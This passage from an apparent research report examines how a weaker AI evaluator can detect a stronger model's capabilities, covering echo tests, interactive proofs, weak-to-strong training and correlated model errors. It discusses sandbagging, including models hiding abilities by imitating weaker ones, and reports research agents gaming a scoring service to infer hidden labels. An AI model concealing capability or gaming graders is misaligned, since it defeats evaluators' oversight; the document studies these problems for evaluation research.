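A smaller version of one of Mahran's examples has four inputs. Each is a worked solution to a maths problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The prober reads only the final answer, so its partition has two classes, the solutions that end in 3 and those that end in 8.

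The prober gives what Mahran calls an *echo test*. It sends the target a solution, and the target passes if it returns anything the prober can't tell apart from the original, which here means any solution with the same final answer. Three targets might reply as follows.

| Input | Target that reads everything | Target that reads only the answer | Target that reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
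| valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
| valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 |

The target that reads everything can tell all four inputs apart, but it gives the same replies as the target that reads only the final answer, so the prober can't know which of the two reads the reasoning. In general, a target with a partition at least as fine as the prober's can ignore whatever the prober doesn't see and appear only as capable as the prober.

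The target that reads only the reasoning can't do the reverse. "Valid, 3" and "valid, 8" look the same to it, so it has to give both the same reply, and one reply can't end in both 3 and 8. If a target can't distinguish two inputs that the prober can, it is certain to fail once the prober has sent both. The failure doesn't mean the target is coarser overall, since this one reads the reasoning and the prober doesn't.

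A pass on all the inputs therefore shows that the target makes every distinction the prober makes, but not how many more it makes, if any. Mahran proves that no test the prober can grade from its own perception shows more about the target's partition than the echo test. So a pass on such a test never establishes that the target makes a distinction the prober can't.

The target's replies can still reveal a distinction that the prober can't make itself. Suppose the prober sends "valid, 3" and "flawed, 3", which look the same to it, and the target calls one sound and the other unsound. If the target always answers the same input in the same way, the prober can infer that the two inputs differed. But language models often sample their replies at random, so the replies may differ by chance. The prober also doesn't learn whether the replies were right.

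### Why an agent cannot report its own blind spots

An agent's report about itself is also a reply, so it too depends only on what the agent perceives. If two inputs look the same to the agent, it will give the same report whichever one it has just seen. A prober asked to list its blind spots can mention tasks it has failed, but it can't tell from its own perception that two inputs differ if they look the same to it.

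This theorem applies only to inputs that the agent sees separately. Two shades of white paint may look the same on different days but different side by side, and in Mahran's terms the pair together is a new input. An agent can also learn about its blind spots from others, as people with colour blindness do. A prober can have another kind of blind spot, where it perceives a distinction but never thinks to test for it. The theorem doesn't show that self-report can't reveal this kind.

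### When a second prober helps

Two probers together can separate a pair of inputs if at least one of them can. So, by Mahran's criterion, adding a prober helps only if it separates a pair that all the existing ones merge. In the example, a second prober that reads only the final answers adds nothing. One that reads only the reasoning separates "valid, 3" from "flawed, 3", and together with the first prober it can tell all four inputs apart. An added prober can therefore help even if it is weaker than the first, and even a strong one adds nothing if it separates no new pair.

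Using both probers makes the echo test harder to pass, because a reply must match the original in its reasoning as well as its answer. The target that reads everything can now prove that it does by passing. But if it keeps replying as it does in the table, it will fail on both flawed solutions, as the answer-only target would. Adding the second prober lets a pass establish more, but the two probers still can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one.

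The criterion doesn't account for how the probers combine their verdicts. Suppose three probers vote on whether a solution is sound, and two check only the answer while the third reads the reasoning. If a flawed solution has the right answer, the first two will outvote the third, and the panel will approve the solution even though one member noticed the flaw. Asking one judge the same question several times adds no new distinctions, but averaging its answers may still reduce random errors. Experiments are needed to measure how much real panels gain from different probers.

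### Random replies and untried inputs

Mahran's main results assume that a target with no memory of earlier questions always gives the same reply to the same input. If replies are random, a target that merges two inputs may pass on both by luck. Its replies to both come from the same distribution, so if it satisfies the prober on one input with probability λ, it can satisfy the prober on the other with probability at most 1 − λ. The chance of passing on both is therefore at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than one quarter. If the prober sends each input five times and the replies are independent, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024, so repetition solves most of this problem. Mahran's theory does not cover targets that remember earlier questions.

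Exhaustive probing is a much less realistic assumption. Suppose the target treats two of 1,000 possible inputs as the same, and can satisfy the prober on one but not the other. A prober that sends 100 of the inputs at random has only a 10% chance of including the one the target fails on. A language model can receive vastly more than 1,000 inputs, and a prober can't even list the ones that would test abilities it hasn't thought of.

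### When code or an experiment does the grading

Many of the best tasks for a weak prober rely on code, proof checkers or records to grade the answers. In Mahran's theory, an agent can be a model alone or a model with its tools, and the limit applies to whichever does the judging. For example, when a program checks the target's factors by multiplying them, the prober only has to read "pass" or "fail".

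An examiner can also use an experiment to distinguish between answers it could not tell apart on its own. If a target model proposes a recipe for a stronger alloy, a laboratory can make the alloy and measure its strength, even if nobody there could have predicted the result.

The limit then depends on the grader. A program that checks only the final number will pass flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and measuring an alloy's strength doesn't show whether the target understood why the alloy is strong. One of Mahran's results holds even with better grading. If a target behaves exactly as a weaker model would, no grader can tell the two apart, because both give the same replies.

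### Telling answers apart is not the same as judging them

Mahran's theorems are about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A target can't do a task that requires a distinction it doesn't make, but a program that only repeats its input passes every echo test without being competent at anything.

This is a serious limitation when the agents are language models, because they can usually quote their prompts. Mahran acknowledges that a system able to copy its prompt has the finest possible partition of its inputs, and that its wrong answers are then failures of competence. The same must be true of a prober. If it reads two proofs, one sound and one with a false step, it can see that the texts differ, so Mahran's theorem doesn't prevent it from giving the right verdicts, but it may be unable to work out which proof is sound. If we instead said that a judge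 merges any two answers to which it gives the same verdict, the theory would only restate the judge's errors.

The theory is therefore most useful when the prober never receives the relevant information, for example because it reads only a summary of a long transcript or the last line of a solution. It is much less useful when the prober has all the information but can't work out what follows from it.

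### How random questions can prove a claim

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) studied an examiner with limited computing time. This examiner, the *verifier*, works in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The *prover* has unlimited computing power but may lie. The verifier corresponds to the prober here, and the prover to the target. This report keeps the names prober and target because "prover" and "prober" are easy to confuse.

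An interactive proof has to meet two conditions. If the claim is true, a target that follows the rules must convince the prober with high probability. If the claim is false, no target may have more than a small chance of convincing the prober. In *Lecture 6*, notes from an MIT course, Rubinfeld and de Castro (2017) require the prober to reach the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time in each case. Repeating the questions makes errors rarer. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the prober doesn't have to trust the target or know its program, as long as the prober can trust its own coin tosses.

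*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives one of the simplest examples. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Anyone who knows how the points of two isomorphic graphs correspond can write the correspondence down for the prober to check. When two graphs are *not* isomorphic, nobody knows of a short written proof that works in every case, but there is an interactive one.

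Take two graphs with points numbered 1 to 6. Graph A is a hexagon, and graph B is two separate triangles. Each round has four steps:

1. The prober secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. It shuffles the numbers of the points at random and sends the target the resulting list of lines.
3. The target says which graph the list came from.
4. The prober compares this with the coin.

The target can give the right answer every time. If it receives the lines 1–4, 4–6, 1–6, 2–3, 3–5 and 2–5, for instance, it can identify the triangle formed by points 1, 4 and 6 and answer B.

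If B is also a hexagon, but with its points numbered differently, each possible hexagon is equally likely after the shuffle, whichever graph the prober chose. The list then gives no information about the coin, so the target can only guess, and its chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty right answers are therefore very strong evidence that the graphs are not isomorphic.

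With six points, the prober could have compared the graphs itself. Flipping a coin and shuffling numbers is still just as simple for graphs with thousands of points, which the prober may have no fast way to compare. The prober never has to recognise a shuffled graph, because it has a record of which one it started from, just as it already has the answer when it plants a solution. The coin flip must stay secret in this protocol, since a target with access to the result could always give the right answer.

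Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that interactive proofs cover every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. One such problem is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Results from 1987 had suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than ordinary ones, according to *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University. Shamir's method turns the claim being proved into a statement about polynomials and checks it at random points, since two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Goldreich and colleagues note that without this randomness, interactive proofs could establish only claims that already have short written proofs.

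Shamir's theorem applies to claims with an exact mathematical definition, so it doesn't show that a weak model can check everything a strong one does. "This is good legal advice", for example, has no such definition. Answering the prober's questions can also take far more computing power than solving the original problem, so a target might play Hex very well and still be unable to prove that its position is winning.

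### From proving a claim to showing an ability

A developer usually wants to know what a target can do, not just whether a particular claim is true. *Proving Computational Ability* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines what it takes to prove an ability. One example uses a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The prober picks a random string v and asks for the input y for which f(y) = v. It can't find y itself, but it can check the reply by computing f(y).

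By their definition, such a test proves an ability only if a program could solve random problems of the same kind by consulting the target. The program is allowed more time if the target passes less often. In the simplest case, it is allowed ten times as long for a target that passes a tenth as often. A convincing manner or a plausible explanation isn't enough, because the target's replies have to contain what the program needs to solve the problems.

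This result is stronger than a pass on Mahran's echo test. It concerns competence, and the prober can lack the ability being tested. Factoring tasks with planted primes provide the same kind of evidence. However, such a test supports conclusions only about problems drawn in the same way.

### Why a failure proves so little

Mahran's theory and interactive proofs don't conflict, because the prober in an interactive proof can grade the replies. In the graph protocol, it can tell any two lists of lines apart and check each reply against its own coin toss. The target is also trying to convince it. The problems Mahran describes arise when the prober can't make a relevant distinction, or when it is used to show that the target lacks an ability.

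Interactive proofs are not designed to show that an ability is absent. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that if a claim is false, nobody has to convince the prober of that. If the target gets only eleven of the twenty answers right, the graphs may be isomorphic, or the target may have been unable to compare them or unwilling to try.

A target can prove that two graphs match by showing how their points correspond, but it can't prove that it lacks an ability, because a target that has the ability could behave in the same way. Staying silent, for example, doesn't prove that you can't speak Hungarian, since a Hungarian speaker can also stay silent. The target's statements about itself have the same weakness. If it falsely claims that it can tell two inputs apart, the right test can expose the claim, but if it falsely claims that it can't, no test of its behaviour can prove it wrong.

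A model's inability can be proved in principle, though. Its weights are a list of numbers, so "no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes this model solve this problem" is a mathematical claim if a program can check the solution. By Shamir's theorem, a powerful enough third party could prove that claim to a prober that had the weights, whether or not the target cooperated. No real computer could carry out such a proof for a large model, but the example shows that the obstacle to proving inability comes from relying on the target's behaviour.

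A successful probe with reliable grading sets a lower bound on what the target can do under the stated conditions, but a failed probe sets no upper bound unless the target cooperates. Barnett and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion from the limits of elicitation. Mahran adds that asking the target harder questions doesn't let the prober notice more in the replies.

In Mahran's definition, a cooperative target passes whenever its partition allows it to, so it must not only be willing to pass but also know what the prober will accept. The chat models that declined to guess who had written a text were not necessarily hiding anything, but an evaluator would have learned little from their refusals about whether they could recognise authors.

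Failure is not a sign of concealment either. In the four-input example, the target that reads only the reasoning fails without concealing anything, while the target that conceals its ability to read the reasoning passes. Mahran recommends including a model that is honestly weak when testing any method for detecting concealment, to measure how often the method wrongly flags it as concealing ability.

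Evaluators can also try to rely less on the target's cooperation by changing its weights. In experiments that Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Noise usually makes a model perform worse, but in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised the scores of models instructed to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless they received a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. These results are consistent with Mahran's theorem, because changing a model's weights makes it a different agent. Both methods can reveal a hidden ability, but a model whose score stays low may still have it. On a difficult task, noise may destroy the ability before it disrupts whatever is concealing it.

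## What weak-to-strong supervision shows about discovery

Greenblatt and colleagues often restored a hidden ability by training the model on a few good examples. A weak prober can't write good examples of something it can't do, so its mistakes would become part of the target's training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of training, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained large language models on labels (answers to the training examples) from much smaller models, and the large models almost always ended up more accurate than their teachers.

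The OpenAI researchers wanted a way to study how people might supervise models that outperform them. They hoped that the large model already had the ability and that the small model's flawed labels would be enough to bring it out. They didn't expect the small model to teach the large one anything new. A weak prober would also depend on the ability already being there and on flawed input being enough to bring it out.

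### How much of the gap a student recovers

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models. The teacher was a small model that learned the task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. The student was a large model that learned from the teacher's labels. Another copy of the large model learned from correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

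PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of 0%, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 100%. PGR ignores the size of the gap, so scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 50%. The ceiling is the large model's score under one kind of elicitation, and the model might do better with other prompts or tools.

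The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Results differed greatly between three kinds of task:

- On 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest teachers, and it fell as the student grew.
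- In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

Reward modelling is the closest of these to a prober's work, because it means judging open-ended answers. With a PGR of 10%, the student in the earlier example would improve from 60% to only 63%, although it could reach 90% with correct labels. A prober that saw the 63% would have little reason to suspect that the student had an ability the prober lacked.

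Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. The most successful was a confidence loss, which replaces each training label with a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's current answer. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually made up 75% of the mixture. If the teacher puts the probability of "yes" at 30% and the student favours "yes", the new label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83% "yes", so the student is trained towards "yes" even though the teacher favoured "no". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

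Using a chain of intermediate-size models, each teaching the next, helped on chess but brought only small gains on the language questions and none in reward modelling. In reward modelling, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. No method worked on every task. In later experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of improving results consistently.

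### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels 100 very similar examples whose correct answer is "yes", but mislabels 30 of them at random. No pattern in the examples predicts the mistakes, so a student that learns whatever pattern it can will answer "yes" every time and be right on all 100. Now suppose the teacher mislabels the 30 longest examples instead. The student can learn "yes, unless the example is long", and will then be right on only 70.

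Burns and colleagues confirmed this with simple classifiers on a set of science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes and did little better than the teacher. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels that they had randomly flipped to match the teacher's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than those labels.

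Prior knowledge also matters. A student that already distinguishes sound from unsound answers needs only a hint that this is the distinction it should report, and the teacher's mistakes fit that distinction poorly. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. (The gain also depends on how different teacher and student are.)

In one experiment, the researchers made it as easy as possible for the student to copy the teacher by adding to every question a sentence that gave the teacher's opinion and asked for the student's. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The questions were the same and the students still had the knowledge to answer them, but their answers no longer showed it. So if a prober trains a target on the prober's labels and the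 target ends up no better than the prober, the target may have learned to predict what the prober would say.

That outcome may be more likely with current models than it was in these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, whereas the student models in their experiments had little practice at imitating small models. A target that has read a lot of text from older models might easily imitate a prober. A weak judge also makes systematic mistakes on a strong target's answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from strong generators, whose mistakes are harder to see. A student could learn to produce or favour wrong answers of this kind.

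### Nearly the whole gap, and how the agents closed it

The highest published figures come from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, on a set of preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

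One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples where the ranking along this direction matches the teacher's label. It then trains the student to prefer the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appear. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the student's own knowledge and consistency, while the weak labels indicate which distinction to look for.

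The agents had a scoring service that a prober would not have. They could submit answers as often as they liked, and the service computed the PGR from correct labels that the agents couldn't see. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept the one with the best score. Others changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods.

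On two other datasets, in mathematics and coding, the agents found ways to score well without using the teacher's labels or the student's hidden abilities. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and in coding, the agents could run the programs. A high PGR therefore doesn't always mean that weak labels have drawn out an ability.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on other data. One worked in both mathematics and coding. The other worked in mathematics but failed in coding, because it relied on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker there. They also took a method that had reached 0.78 with the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger production model. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect they had not elicited the model's preferences well. Weak labels can evidently recover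 almost all of a gap in one setting, but the result depends on the models, the data and access to a score.

### What supervision takes for granted

Discovery starts before supervision, when the prober thinks of a capability to test. Burns and colleagues started with existing datasets, so they already knew which task to test, had thousands of examples, and knew that each had a right answer. In the formula for the chance of a discovery, P(think) and P(valid | think) were both 1. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about P(show), the elicitation step. A method for training models to identify authors doesn't help a prober that never thinks of testing for that ability.

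The teachers, small models that performed poorly, had also learned from thousands of correct labels for the task. A prober exploring an ability it lacks usually has no such labels to learn from, and the labels it produces may be much worse than the teachers' were. If they are no better than chance, the target can't even learn from them which distinction to report.

The ceiling also requires correct labels, as does the student's score. Burns and colleagues had these labels because they used existing tasks to stand in for future ones. They note that nobody will have them for tasks that only superhuman models can do. If a developer's strongest model has an ability beyond that of every available prober and person, the developer knows neither the numerator nor the denominator of the PGR.

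One part of the analogy still holds, which is that labels can bring out an ability the labeller lacks. The clearest case is in image recognition, where the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student used features from DINO, a model that had learned from images without category labels. The researchers left DINO unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. This classifier reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the PGR was 41.5%.

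With a threshold θ of 60%, the student has this capability and AlexNet lacks it, even though AlexNet had the advantage of learning from correct labels. AlexNet's labels gave the student the names of the categories, and DINO's features let it distinguish images that AlexNet didn't reliably tell apart. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the project, similarly claims that, in language tasks, students were right on hard problems where the teacher failed.

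It is less clear how far this extends to problems much harder than the labelled ones. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before the training, or slightly worse. A prober that can label only the easy examples of a task may thus bring out a model's ability on easier problems but not on the hardest ones.

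### Training the target as a probe

A prober that has thought of a task could still use training to find out whether the target can do it. It might write 2,000 yes-or-no questions of one kind, answer them as well as it can, and have the developer train a copy of the target on half of the questions with the prober's answers. The trained copy would then answer the other 1,000, which the prober has already answered.

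Prompting takes less compute than training, so it should come first, and training is unnecessary if a good prompt reveals the ability. Burns and colleagues found that, on many tasks, giving their largest models five examples with correct answers in the prompt worked about as well as training them. With weak labels in the prompt, the largest students also did at least as well as they did after ordinary training on such labels.

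An expert can find out whether the training worked without checking all 1,000 answers. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Suppose they disagree on 250 questions, and an expert checks 50 of these at random and finds the target right on 40. The target is then right on about 200 of the disputed questions and the prober on about 50, which puts the target about 15 percentage points ahead over all 1,000. This gives only the difference between their scores, which could be 75% and 60% or 95% and 80%. The expert also has to check some of the answers the models agree on to find out whether the prober lacks the ability.

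The target may also outperform the prober only because training averaged out the prober's random mistakes, which takes no special ability. The developer could test for this by training a fresh copy of the prober on the same labels. If the copy improves as much as the target did, the gain comes from averaging. If only the target improves, it must have used an ability the prober lacks.

Without an expert, there is weaker evidence that the target has an ability. Burns and colleagues suggest that a successful student should disagree with its teacher when the teacher is wrong, need little change to bring out the ability, and give answers that are consistent with one another. Researchers might be able to measure these properties without correct labels. But a prober that can't detect its own errors can measure only how often the target disagrees with it, not whether the target is right when it does.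 Consistency can also mislead. A target that always prefers the longer of two replies will choose the same one whichever order they appear in, even if the shorter reply is better.

The prober can't tell when to stop training. On the language questions, students often improved at first and then began to learn their teachers' mistakes. When the researchers used correct labels to choose the best stopping point, the PGR was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. When they chose it using the weak labels instead, the PGR was about 10 points lower than with the correct labels. The confidence loss reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

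The prober can leave some hard problems with planted solutions out of the training and use them to test the trained target. Testing requires far fewer correct answers than training the target on them would. If the target fails, it may lack the ability or may have learned to imitate the prober.

### Testing a prober with people who know the answer

Before relying on a weak prober, a developer can try it on abilities that someone else can check. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a design for a related purpose, which she called *sandwiching*. The model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group. The first group tries to get the model to perform as well as the second group could. For example, people who speak only English might try to train a model to translate French as well as bilingual trainers could.

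The experts must not help before they compare the results at the end. In a reply to a comment on the post, Cotra agreed that they should be entirely absent from the training. Otherwise, the test would measure what the method achieves with expert help, which developers won't have when the method matters most.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each of these.

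| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants and the model did better together than either did alone, so people who couldn't reliably answer the questions still got more out of the model than automatic prompting did. To cross-examine it, some asked in a separate conversation whether each answer was true or false and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations that they could look up. A weaker model could use the same techniques on a target.

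But the participants also became confident in wrong answers. On 84 MMLU questions, their combined votes indicated 99% confidence, the highest possible, though only 81% of those answers were correct. A prober this overconfident about another model's abilities would mislead a developer.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. The researchers excluded another person from each task who, without help, scored far above the others and above the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't have, though participants' accuracy hardly rose from the first half of the questions to the second. More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to an open-ended task. Users who know little about software development work with a model to specify a product,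 and an expert evaluator joins only at the end.

In all these experiments, the less capable group knows what the task is. To test discovery, the evaluators would have to withhold that information from the prober. For example, they could use the peer reviews from Desai and colleagues' study, with Claude Fable 5.2 as the target and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the prober. They would give the prober the reviews among many other documents, without telling it that authorship mattered, and see whether it tested for authorship.

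Evaluators could help the prober in stages, giving it a hint about the subject, then the task itself, and finally the correct answers. If the prober succeeds only after it receives the task, it had failed to come up with that task. If it also needs the answers, it had trouble recognising success. The evaluators would also have to count the abilities it wrongly attributes to the target, because a prober that lists every possible ability would include the real ones.

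Author identification is now a publicly known ability, so a new prober may have read about it. The evaluators could instead train the target to do something they have invented, such as reading a new cipher, and see whether the prober finds it. They would then know what the prober should find, but an ability taught in a short course of training may be easier or harder to find than one that developed along with everything else the model learned.

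### When no expert knows the answer

Sandwiching needs experts, and for some abilities there may be none. Cotra discusses this case in an appendix. She starts by assuming that if a method has let several less capable groups match more capable ones, in several fields, it has a good chance of still working when models slightly surpass the best people. This assumption is reasonable for small steps but harder to apply to abilities that nobody has named, because the tests supporting it would all have used known abilities.

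Experts who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for instance, may not know what a patient has but be sure it isn't a particular heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using such judgements to estimate a model's performance on questions that span several specialties.

Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A third of the target's wrong answers will then be the ruled-out option. If the target chooses that option on 10% of questions, it is wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%. The prober can estimate this without anyone knowing the correct answer to any question.

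However, experts usually rule out the least plausible options, which a strong target is unlikely to choose. If the target in the example chose the ruled-out option only 2% of the time, the same calculation would put its accuracy at 94% instead of 70%. To avoid this, the evaluators could randomly choose a specialist for each question and an option for that specialist to judge, then discard the cases where the specialist can't tell. But the remaining cases will tend to be the easy ones.

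## Whether related models miss the same things

If no expert is available, a developer can ask a second model to check the first one's verdicts, or to propose tasks the first one missed. This helps only if the two models don't make the same mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this problem by giving many models the same test questions and comparing their wrong answers.

Such comparisons can show that related models give the same wrong answers to questions put to them both, but not that they share blind spots, meaning questions that neither would have thought to ask. Shared errors make a second model less useful for checking tasks and recognising success, while shared blind spots make it less useful for thinking of abilities to test.

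Two models can make the same errors without overlooking the same capabilities when they test another model, or vice versa. Both may give the same wrong date for a battle and still propose a quiz on military history. Claude Fable 5.2 is far better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at naming the author of a peer review, but neither might propose testing another model for that ability.

### Correcting agreement for chance

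Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two models that are each right half the time will agree in this way on only 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look similar even when their errors are unrelated.

An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that corrects for both, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

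CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model usually gives each option some probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. If every question has n options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, then

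chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that two unrelated models are both right. The second is the chance that they pick the same wrong option, if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and always put all their probability on one option. The first gets 80 right and the second 70. They are both right on 65 questions and both wrong on 15, and on nine of those they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 74 questions, so observed agreement is 0.74. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.58, and CAPA is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 15, CAPA would fall to 0.17, while error consistency would be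 0.47 in both cases. Two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate would agree on about 90% of such questions, compared with 74% for this pair, but their CAPA would be 0.

CAPA does not correct for difficulty. Suppose half of the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and on the other half each model has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each model then scores 70%. Two of them would have a CAPA of 0.25, although all they share is that the same questions are hard for both. A positive CAPA therefore doesn't by itself show that two models have the same misconceptions.

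### What similarity does to judging and training

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar the models were and how accurate they really were. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

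The bias extended beyond the judge's own model family. Across all nine judges, a model's score had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the judge. Some of this correlation is fair, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. But when Goel and colleagues held accuracy fixed, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. So a prober that resembles its target is likely to accept some wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes.

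Similarity also seems to limit what a student model learns from a weaker teacher. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors before training were less like the teacher's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

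Burns and colleagues had explained such gains mainly by abilities the student already had. Goel and colleagues argue that the teacher also passes on knowledge. They looked at test questions that the teacher got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the teacher's labels instead, the student got 42.2% of these right. This evidence is weaker than it may appear because each question has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, whether or not the change reflects something the teacher knew.

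If teachers do pass on knowledge, however, then when a developer trains the target on a prober's labels to find out what the target can do, part of the improvement may be new learning rather than an ability it already had. The "weak" teachers in these experiments had something to teach, since they scored 4.1 percentage points higher than the students did before training, but a prober would have no such lead on an ability it lacks.

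Third, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, as measured by CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

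### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. For each pair of models, they take the questions that both got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. Their data come from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University.

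| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | no consistent data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

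The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic with the others held fixed. A shared developer and a shared architecture both matter, but models with neither in common still agree far more often than random guessers would. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than the developer. The last row is of most concern to a developer that needs a prober for its strongest model, since the most capable candidates are the most likely to repeat that model's mistakes.

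Random guessing is too low a baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that on every four-option question, one wrong answer attracts 70% of the models that err and the other two attract 15% each. Two unrelated models that both err will then choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time, not 33.3%. So some of the 60% agreement on HELM could come from how people write exam questions.

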